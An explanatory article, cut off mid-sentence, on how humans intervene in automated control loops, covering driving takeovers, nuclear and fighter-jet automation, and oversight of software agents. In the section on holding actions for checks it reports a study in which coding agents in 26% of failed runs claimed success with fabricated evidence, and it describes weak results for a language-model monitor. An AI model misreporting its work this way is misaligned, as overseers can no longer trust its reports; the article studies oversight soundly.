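# When and how humans should intervene in an AI system's control loop

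## What a human can change in a machine's control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a system observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. One pass through the cycle is a step. Thermostats and autopilots work this way, and so do software agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands on a computer until a job is done. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers use different terms for the same parts of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches the engineer's controller to the machine-learning researcher's agent, and the control law, the rule that turns measurements into control inputs, to the agent's policy. People can intervene in a loop while it runs, in ways that differ in what they change and how quickly the person has to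 act.

As a car drives itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h), its sensors detect the lane markings and a lorry ahead. The driving software chooses a steering angle and how much to brake or accelerate, the motors carry this out, and the sensors take the next reading. A human driver runs a similar cycle. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) puts it at 100 to 500 milliseconds for someone parking a conventional car. At motorway speed, the car covers 3 to 15 metres in that time. Most single steps matter little because the next one can undo them, but the cycle continues even if no one has decided what to do.

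Another example is a software agent that moves a company's customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent reads the list of tables, writes and runs a command that copies one of them, and reads the result, such as a row count. If the count matches the old server's, the agent goes on to the next table. A step may take a second or twenty minutes, and the agent can pause between steps, even overnight, without harming the data. A few steps can't be undone, though, such as deleting the old tables, and the command that does this is a single line that looks much like the lines around it in the log.

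### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention is any human act that changes what the system would otherwise have done. It helps to write a step down. Let $o_t$ be what the system observes at step $t$, let $g$ be the goals, plans and limits it works under, and let $\pi$ be its policy. The action is then

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, g)$$

and a person can get at it from three sides.

In a takeover, the human replaces $\pi$ and chooses the actions until handing the task back. For example, the driver takes the wheel and steers around a piece of debris, or the engineer in charge of the database stops the agent and types the remaining copy commands by hand.

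A correction changes or blocks a single action $a_t$ and leaves the policy $\pi$ in control. If the car begins to pull out in front of a faster one, the driver can cancel the lane change, and the car keeps driving itself in its lane. If the engineer spots a command that would copy a table to the wrong place, she can correct it, then let the agent run it and continue.

Longer-horizon input changes $g$, and through it every later action that depends on $g$. For example, the driver picks another destination or tells the car to keep a bigger gap. Before the agent starts, the engineer writes a plan for it to copy first, compare the counts, and delete nothing on the old server. The instruction changes no particular action when the person gives it, but it may change many later ones, some in ways the person did not foresee.

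A takeover is hard to tell from a correction when the human acts only briefly. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules under which national authorities approve driver assistance systems, defines a "driver override" as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. That covers both a half-second tug at the wheel and ten minutes of manual driving. The distinction depends on who chooses the next action. If the system does, the tug was a correction.

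Takeover is part of what human-factors researchers call traded control, where either the human or the computer does the task at any one time. Under shared control, both work on it at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same steering wheel, so there is no clear moment of intervention. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) compares the two in a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

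Herrmann illustrates all three kinds with a car that is parking itself. The driver might see a group of preschoolers coming and halt the car until they have passed, which blocks its next move but leaves the parking to the system. The driver might instead notice that the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, and park by hand. Or the driver might tell the system, for this parking space only, to change direction at a greater distance from the obstacle. Herrmann ranks halting as the least mental effort. Steering by hand comes second because it can rely on practised routine, and changing the threshold takes the most effort because the driver has to anticipate what the change will do. Herrmann based the ranking on a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on drivers.

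Herrmann also uses "intervention" only for temporary changes and calls permanent ones reconfigurations. By that definition, a standing ban on deletions is not an intervention, although it may shape the migration more than any takeover. A broader definition that includes both kinds of change is more useful for comparing them.

Builders of software agents have arrived at much the same division, mostly by making tools. Cocoa supports longer-horizon input. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on making sense of long agent runs, describes it as letting researchers and agents write a plan together and take turns carrying it out. AGDebugger supports corrections by letting a programmer pause an agent and edit its behaviour, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) lists it among several similar tools. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents in which users can revise an agent's long-term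 objective through one channel and give it immediate commands through another. The paper argues that trying to steer an agent by repeated small instructions leads to brittle behaviour.

When people can intervene in any way they like, their other tasks seem to affect which way they choose. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) reports on people who shared a creative workspace with an agent as it worked. They stepped in and did the work directly when they had nothing else to do and thought this would improve the result. When they had their own work to do, they gave verbal guidance if they thought that would be enough.

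In robotics, confusing different kinds of human intervention distorts the records. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes taking control, which prevents harm, from a corrective action, which supplies an example to learn from, and an approval, which authorises a change. If a laboratory doesn't record these separately, it can count the same rescue as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of the robot's autonomy.

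### Reactive and deliberative tasks

In a reactive task, such as keeping a car in its lane, the next action must come within seconds or less, so waiting itself makes the outcome worse. In a deliberative task, the system can usually pause while a person thinks. Moving a database is mostly deliberative.

These words describe tasks, and one machine can have both kinds. The self-driving car has to brake for the lorry now, but it could safely take a minute to choose a motorway exit. Standards for automated driving make roughly the same distinction. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time operational and tactical functions of driving, excluding strategic ones such as scheduling the trip or selecting destinations and waypoints. UNECE counts steering and speed control as operational, and the real-time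 planning of manoeuvres as tactical. The urgency of a tactical function depends on the situation. A lane change to pass a slow lorry can wait, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second has under seven seconds to make the same change if its exit is 200 metres away.

The two kinds of task are often nested. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remote control, defined "supervisory control" as people setting subgoals from time to time for a computer that closes an inner control loop by itself (quoted in Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*). Choosing a car's route is part of the slow outer loop, whereas grabbing the wheel is an intervention in the fast inner one.

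Deliberative work can become reactive. Suppose the company keeps its web shop open during the migration and the copying fills up the disk on the live server. Customers start to see errors within seconds, and pausing the agent while a person thinks is no longer harmless. The intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where stepping in no longer helps, depends as much on what is happening at the time as on the kind of machine.

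### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Hobbs and Li, who work on aircraft and spacecraft, relate these terms to the pace of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each action before it goes ahead, which suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts by itself, which suits cases where human decisions might come too slowly. Hobbs and Li also describe a human "out of the loop", for systems that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

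That is reasonable advice on when to use each, but pace is a poor way to define them, since a slow system can run without approval just as well as a fast one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by cause and effect. A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the human can still prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An approval gate, a point where the system stops until a person agrees, puts that person in the loop. A veto, the power to stop an action that goes ahead if the person does nothing, puts the person on the loop because it can only redirect a process that runs anyway.

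This definition conflicts with ordinary usage in some cases. An engineer who clicks "approve" on every command without reading any of them is in the loop, because each command needs the click. An engineer who has only a veto, reads every command closely and finds nothing to object to is on the loop, and has made no causal difference to any of the commands. The definition therefore doesn't depend on how much attention the person pays. It also leaves out what the law requires of a human overseer, which Baum and Laux treat as a further requirement that the person be prepared and able to act.

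On-the-loop control can be divided by timing into three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system and can step in before an output takes effect. This is the only mode in which they can alter a decision under way. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews what has already happened, for instance in daily logs, and changes how the system will behave next time. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets constraints or permissions before the system acts and can revise them after seeing how it behaves.

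Elapsed time does not settle which mode applies. If a batch of decisions takes effect only after an evening review, Baum and Laux still call the review synchronous, with a delay. (If the batch cannot go out without a sign-off, the reviewer looks more like a gate by their own definition. The example works best where the batch goes out at a fixed hour unless the reviewer pulls something from it.)

The main example is a car whose driver holds several of these positions at once. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in real time, so nobody is meaningfully on the loop synchronously. But a driver who can adjust the braking system's sensitivity or trigger distance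 beforehand has anticipatory control over it.

The same distinctions apply to the database agent. If it has to ask before deleting anything, the engineer is a gate for deletions. The engineer can also watch the agent copy tables and stop it. Reading the log the next morning and changing the instructions is asynchronous control, and giving the agent an account without permission to delete is anticipatory control.

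Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process one means. Suppose an engineer must press "start" before a migration runs through four hundred commands. The engineer is in the loop for the migration and on the loop for each command. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore means very little until someone names the decision.

Takeovers and corrections both require a human to be present when they happen. A correction can happen at a gate, where the engineer edits the command before approving it, or through a veto. Longer-horizon input is mostly anticipatory or asynchronous, but there are exceptions. For example, Baum and Laux count the driver as in the loop for the destination because the car they describe cannot set or change one without human input.

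### Where the levels of automation change in kind

An older scheme puts all this on a single scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) discusses remotely controlled vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water, and distinguishes ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything except the final execution, which the computer takes over. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) reworks the scheme so that designers can choose a separate level for each function of a system.

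In the middle of the 1978 list, which Tsamados and colleagues reprint, the computer at level 5 selects an action and implements it if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". By 2000, level 6 gave the human only "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, moving from 5 to 6 is one more step up in machine authority, like moving from 4 to 5. Baum and Laux point out that this step also changes the human's role from approving an action to stopping one that will otherwise go ahead, and that the scale doesn't mark this change.

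Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the engineer is at lunch when the agent reaches the command that deletes the old tables. Under level 5, the agent waits for approval, so the tables are still there when the engineer returns. Under level 6, with a ten-minute veto, the agent deletes them because the engineer hasn't seen the notice. For the car's brakes, level 6 is better, because the car would travel 60 metres closer to the lorry during a two-second wait for approval.

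Tsamados and colleagues report other complaints about the levels, including a lack of guidance on fitting them to a given context and doubts about their empirical validation. The idea has lasted anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, starts its history of autonomy levels with Sheridan and Verplank. It adopts a newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the user's role. At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent must ask before consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The approval requirement for consequential actions therefore disappears between levels 4 and 5, and again the numbering doesn't show this.

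In cars, the driver's control can change within a single level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5 by the roles of human and machine. UNECE places all the assistance systems under Regulation 171 at SAE level 2. These include systems that carry out "driver-confirmed" manoeuvres, which the driver must approve first, and "system-initiated" ones, which the driver can only override. The driver stays responsible in both cases. When the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, adopted a further draft series of amendments to the regulation, Norway's representative expressed reservations, saying that the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

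## How much time there is to intervene

A person can prevent a bad outcome only during the intervention window, which runs from when the person could first notice a sign of an error to the point of no return. The person's response time has to fit within this window. Response time is the time needed to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus any communication delay, such as video lag for someone supervising a car remotely.

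Let $W$ be the length of the window and $R$ the response time. People respond quickly on some occasions and slowly on others, so an average response that fits inside the window proves little. A designer who can tolerate failure in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of emergencies can rely on human intervention only if

$$\Pr(R > W) \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the window has to be long enough for all but the slowest 1% of responses.

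Suppose the self-driving car comes round a bend at 30 metres per second and a lorry is standing in its lane 150 metres ahead. The driver can see the lorry, but the car doesn't brake. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs $v^2/2a = 900/16 \approx 56$ metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 94 metres, which the car covers in 3.1 seconds. Suppose also that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 seconds and $\sigma = 0.5$, so most are near the median and a few are much longer. (These response times are made up, not measured.) The mean response time is 2.3 seconds, which is fast enough, but 19% of responses come too late, and the slowest 1% take more than 6.4 seconds.

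The point of no return also depends on which outcome one wants to prevent. A driver who takes 4 seconds to start braking will hit the lorry, but at about 20 metres per second instead of 30. Braking at that point is too late to prevent the crash but can still make it less deadly.

### Early errors and late signs

Tasks that can wait avoid this problem only if the person overseeing them knows there is a reason to pause. If the database agent can wait overnight between two commands, the engineer has hours to think, which is enough time for even the slowest response. But software agents often give no sign that a pause is needed until late.

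*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with tests that check only the final result. The agents combined seven language models with three scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to the terminal. For each run, annotators reviewed the whole record and marked three steps: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure but was not always the first error; the step after which the agent never made a correct recovery; and the first observable sign of trouble, such as an error message. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently read the run and settled each one. They agreed closely on all three steps.

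Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. The median point at which a run became unrecoverable was around step 12, and the median first visible sign of failure came around step 16. Going by these medians, a run is already unrecoverable by the time a human could see that something is wrong.

The medians also make the time for repair look longer than it was. When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap within each run, the agent had a median of one step in which to fix its error, not the five that subtracting 7 from 12 suggests. About 39% of decisive errors left no step for recovery, but 44% left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps.

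In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page of the site. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository, which wasn't in that folder.

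This example also shows a limit of the study. A person who looked in at step 15 could have moved the files to the right folder in a few seconds. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean that the agent didn't recover, and they note that recovery may still have been possible. For a human with other skills, the point of no return is often later, and there may be none in a test environment that anyone can reset. The lateness of the signs is the more worrying result for human oversight, because it doesn't depend on who does the repair.

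Someone who reads the agent's commands closely might notice an error before any message appears. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reader. They cut 600 runs, half of them successful, at 2,659 points and asked the model at each point whether the run had already become unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable, and its median lead time was zero. An engineer who knows the system well might do better, but the study didn't test human readers.

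All seven agent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. The agents passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. Those rates are weak evidence about how often current agents fail. The timing of errors may also have changed, so the pattern needs to be checked in newer agents.

### Measuring when a run is lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested newer agents and located the damage by experiment instead of by reading. They define the value of a run after step $t$ as the chance that the agent still succeeds if it continues from there:

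$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t, \pi, B - t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $B - t$ is the number of steps it has left. To estimate $V$, they rebuilt the state of the computer after step $t$, gave the agent its own history and let it carry on many times with different random seeds. The estimate is the share of these continuations that passed the task's tests. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program: 9 of 32 continuations started just before the search succeeded, but none of the 32 started just after it did.

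The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, and worked on real bug reports from open-source projects. Shen and colleagues traced 47 of its failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. The decisive step, where the value fell most, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. This was the first step from which they could say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success stayed below 15%. At ten seconds a step, a person would have one minute to intervene between the two.

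Little on the screen would have alarmed anyone during that minute. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, and in 81% of the decisive steps the agent only read something. It formed a wrong idea of the bug while reading and acted on it later. In 30 of the 47 runs the value declined gradually over many steps, so a person could not have saved the run by correcting a single action.

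Both studies found that the damage happens early, although their exact figures are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues observed each run only once, so a run that didn't recover may still have had a fair chance of recovering. They also relied on annotators to find the decisive error, which Shen and colleagues show to be difficult. Four language models that marked the first mistake in the 47 runs named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. At about two thirds of the marked steps tested, the chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still didn't fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps tested. This doesn't refute the labels in Zhao's study, because those annotators answered a different question and checked each other's work, but it does make the general finding that the damage happens early more reliable than the specific figure of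 step 7.

Restarting an agent at the right time can raise its success rate. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent once a fresh start was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing would raise the rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. The calculation assumes that nobody restarts a run that was going to succeed. When they tested 240 restarts at such points, the agent succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting where language models flagged the first mistake made results worse by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest of these models also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

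A supervisor can't use these value curves during a run, since each one takes hundreds of reruns of a finished run. Some of the losses also reflect the step limit, since 31% of the continuations failed because they ran out of steps. A second, weaker agent gave a similar result, with the decisive step at a median of 27%, but that agent was from the same model family. Neither study covers the strongest agents of late 2026, which may make fewer early errors or hide them better.

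### Ways to widen the window

Detecting a problem earlier leaves more time to intervene. In the driving example above, the lorry would have to be visible from about 250 metres to leave time for 99% of drivers' responses. For a software agent, it helps to write down what counts as a mistake. When Zhao and colleagues gave their monitor the task's requirements, it caught 22% of the cases in which the agent had ignored one, up from 3%. Agents can also test their assumptions before acting on them. Untested assumptions caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other type. If the database agent prints the name of the server it is connected to before it copies anything, a wrong connection shows up at step 2.

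Slowing down delays the point of no return. At 20 metres per second instead of 30, the car needs only 25 metres to brake and takes longer to cover the rest of the distance. The window for intervening doubles to 6.25 seconds, and the share of responses that come too late drops from 19% to about 1%. With software, pausing after every command helps only if someone checks the results during the pause. Moving one small table first and waiting a day while staff work with it would be more useful, because ordinary use produces signs of trouble that the agent's own log doesn't.

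Reversible steps can delay the point of no return much further. The agent can rename the old tables and leave them on the server for a month instead of deleting them. People then have weeks to repair a mistake that would otherwise have been final within a second. Restoring the old tables fully fixes the mistake only until customers start placing orders on the new server, though. After that, going back means losing the new orders or merging them by hand, so the point of no return may come well before anyone deletes the old tables.

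A log of commands is less reliable than a saved copy for restoring an agent's past state. Shen and colleagues had to rebuild past states by rerunning logged commands, and the results matched in only 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that changed between executions. For the runs they could rebuild, they saved a copy of the agent's isolated environment every few steps, which let them return to those points repeatedly. Such a copy can restore files but can't recall an email or undo a payment, so actions that reach outside the environment need some other protection.

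One such protection is to hold the action until someone or something has checked it. While the deletion command waits for approval, it can't reach its point of no return, so a slow response only causes delay. (Whether the protection is worth the delay is a separate question.) The check must not depend on the agent's own account, though. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim success, mostly starting after the run was beyond recovery. A separate script should therefore count the rows before an engineer approves the deletion, because the agent may report matching counts without having counted anything.

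None of this helps much when a lorry is 60 metres away. The car can't hold its position while the driver decides, and nobody can reverse a collision. When the time available is shorter than people's slower responses and nobody can extend it, the machine has to act by itself. Engineers worked out how to do this for nuclear reactors and fighter aircraft long before language models existed, with people acting at the start of the emergency in one case and at the end in the other.

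### Nuclear plants: automation first, operators later

Designers of a nuclear plant must decide whether to rely on operators or an automatic system to respond to an accident such as a broken reactor pipe. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) sets minimum times that the design must allow before the plant's safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. If the plant can't allow that much time, the action has to be automatic.

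Under the standard described in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014), operators get a fixed time for diagnosis and a further time to act, which increases by one minute for each separate manipulation, such as closing a valve.

| Expected events per reactor per year | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation (minutes) |
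|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The figures come from simulator measurements pooled across plants. They use estimates at the 95% level instead of averages, which corresponds to the feasibility condition with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Rarer events get more time, presumably because crews have less practice with them. The society has since replaced this edition with *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers methods for calculating and validating the times.

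The German 30-minute rule is simpler. It requires automatic systems to handle the event without the operators for the first half hour. British guidance takes the same approach. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that operators are most likely to make errors just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The 30-minute figure is meant to give operators more time by making designers build large enough safety systems, for example with enough cooling water to last until people are ready. ONR didn't derive it from a study of how long operators need.

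Operators may still start a safety system early in that half hour, or try to repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple cases. Much of the half hour is for diagnosis, and a crane driver, for example, has almost nothing to diagnose. The driver is already in control of the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds to them by stopping the crane.

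Assuming a longer response time makes the calculated consequences of a leak worse, because the leak runs longer before anyone acts, and this shrinks the calculated safety margin. Lee and colleagues object that Korean plants assume 30 minutes even for fairly common events. For a break in the line that draws off reactor coolant for cleaning, they suggest 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common one takes the event to be, but say plants would need to verify the shorter times first.

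That verification was incomplete at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. In 1996 the plant's operating company changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling to another source of water, assuming that operators would have 11.3 minutes to do it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), reports that the company lacked evidence for the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close. Its simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and its crew trials left out the extra actions the failure would require. The analysis also ignored possible operator mistakes. The company therefore had evidence for the ordinary case but not for cases like the stuck valve, which make up most of the slow tail.

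It is less certain how much automation improves safety. In *Item B-17*, an assessment of whether to require more automation, the NRC assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. These figures were for a rough estimate made in 1982, and the NRC called the uncertainties very large. It eventually closed the matter without new requirements, reasoning that better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

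### Fighter aircraft: the pilot first, automation last

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the roles are reversed, and the machine intervenes in the human's control. It runs in the background on F-16 fighters and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system doesn't interrupt the pilot until the last instant before a predicted crash, when it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).

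Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when its automatic collision avoidance system rolled it upright, climbed and levelled off. A warning could not have helped because the pilot was unconscious. The air force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving at least 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

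Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and interrupting them would itself be dangerous, so an automatic ground collision avoidance system waits until the last instant to act, even though acting two seconds earlier would leave more room for error. Hobbs and Li report that the system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and had the system act only after a human pilot would have. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) adds that early activations reduce pilots' trust in the system. A gentle recovery can do the same, since the pilot may feel that a sharper pull a moment later would have been enough. Pilots who lose trust can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists both abilities among the system's requirements.

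Acting so late also means the system doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is awake, distracted or carrying out a plan, because a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. To act this late, the system must locate the point of no return almost to the second. An aircraft's computer can calculate it from the terrain map and the aircraft's known performance, and a car's emergency brake can do something similar with distance and speed. There is no such formula for a coding agent. Shen and colleagues could locate the point only afterwards, by rerunning the agent hundreds of times.

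## Immediate takeover by a human

When a self-driving car on a motorway meets something it can't handle, it usually signals the driver to take control. Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works the other way, with the machine taking control from the pilot. At SAE level 3, or conditional automation, the car relies on a driver who is allowed to look away but has to take over on request. At level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time and often takes over without any request.

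### From request to stable control

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, its driver is answering messages on the car's screen, and its cameras detect roadworks closing the lane 300 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach them in ten seconds. The driver then goes through five stages.

| Stage | What the driver does | Who controls the car |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hears, sees or feels the warning | The car |
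| Turning away | Stops typing, looks up, reaches for the wheel | The car |
| Rebuilding a picture of the scene | Sees the closed lane, checks the mirrors, looks for a gap | The car, which may already be slowing |
| First deliberate input | Brakes or steers on purpose | Control passes to the driver |
| Stable control | Steadies the car's speed and position in the lane | The driver, sometimes with help from the car |

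Researchers disagree about which of these moments ends the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint chose this over the moment when the hands reach the wheel because reaching is largely a reflex, and its duration varies little between situations. Most of the variation comes from the third stage, where the driver works out what is going on.

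A car can easily detect whether a driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that both correlate only weakly with a safe takeover. Its model of the driver's first seconds in control includes errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to anything approaching fast, and a delay between deciding and acting. The model adjusts these to each driver based on how they steer and brake during the takeover. In tests with 41 people, it detected more hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that didn't adjust. A car with such a model could intervene before a bad takeover led to a crash.

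Regulators are considering something similar. In papers before GRVA, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed that the car should give up control gradually as the driver takes it, rather than at a single moment, as it does now. The car would increase its own control again if the handover was making it unsafe.

### How long it takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over. According to Liang and colleagues, the analysis covered 520 takeover cases, with mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request was a sound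 or vibration and not just a light. Age had no consistent effect.

Traffic and hazards often affect a takeover more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a driving simulator. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to a crashed vehicle than to a pedestrian, and the type of hazard made more difference than a conversation or memory task.

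Takeover times are right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest, as in the earlier example of the stationary lorry. Zhang and colleagues found that studies with longer average times also had wider spreads, so the average is an especially poor guide in the situations that take drivers longest to understand.

Giving drivers more time generally improves takeovers, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe this relation as an inverted U. Drivers with too little time overreact or crash, while those with more understand the scene and act calmly. If they get far more time than they need, the outcome slowly gets worse again, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm. Nobody has measured the whole curve. Past the peak, mostly comfort and efficiency decline, while safety tends to level off. Where the peak falls depends on what the researchers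 were aiming for. One team tested times between 3 and 60 seconds and judged 10 acceptable, and another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The review proposes that the car should set the time for each takeover separately:

$$T_{\text{budget}} = \hat{T}_{\text{takeover}} + B$$

Here $\hat{T}_{\text{takeover}}$ is the car's prediction of how long this driver will need in this situation. $B$ is a buffer for errors in the prediction and for the manoeuvre itself, since takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers. From ten studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. With these averages, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to make its request about 260 metres before the roadworks.

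The six-second figure partly reflects which times researchers chose to test. In eight of those ten studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares 4 seconds with 7 and recommends 7 hasn't shown that 9 would be worse.

The formula is also partly circular, because drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. In one of the reviewed experiments, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and 3.47 when they had 11. If a car predicts a slow takeover and gives the driver more time, the takeover will probably be even slower. This isn't necessarily bad, as the driver may be using the extra time to check the mirrors, but it means that takeover times depend on how quickly drivers are willing to take over as well as how quickly they can.

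### Simulators and real roads

Most of these times come from simulators, and takeovers on real roads can be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average across the published experiments. But the manufacturers were testing automated cars in California with trained drivers who were supposed to be ready, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly someone answering messages would take over. Simulator times are also limited as evidence, because nobody can get hurt and participants who have already had one surprise expect another.

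A simulator study also usually measures response time from a request to take over. Ordinary drivers of level 2 cars often act because they don't like what the car is doing, so there may be no request to measure from. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They selected 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each system decides to disengage. Even so, the time at which the system switched off isn't enough by itself to establish whether the driver or the system acted first.

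The risk of a collision often kept rising after the driver took control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value in the five seconds after disengagement was below its lowest value in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

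This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. They may have taken over because things were already getting worse, and nobody knows what the system would have done. The measure can also fall while the driver is braking hard enough. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ how much harder the car is braking than the one ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate

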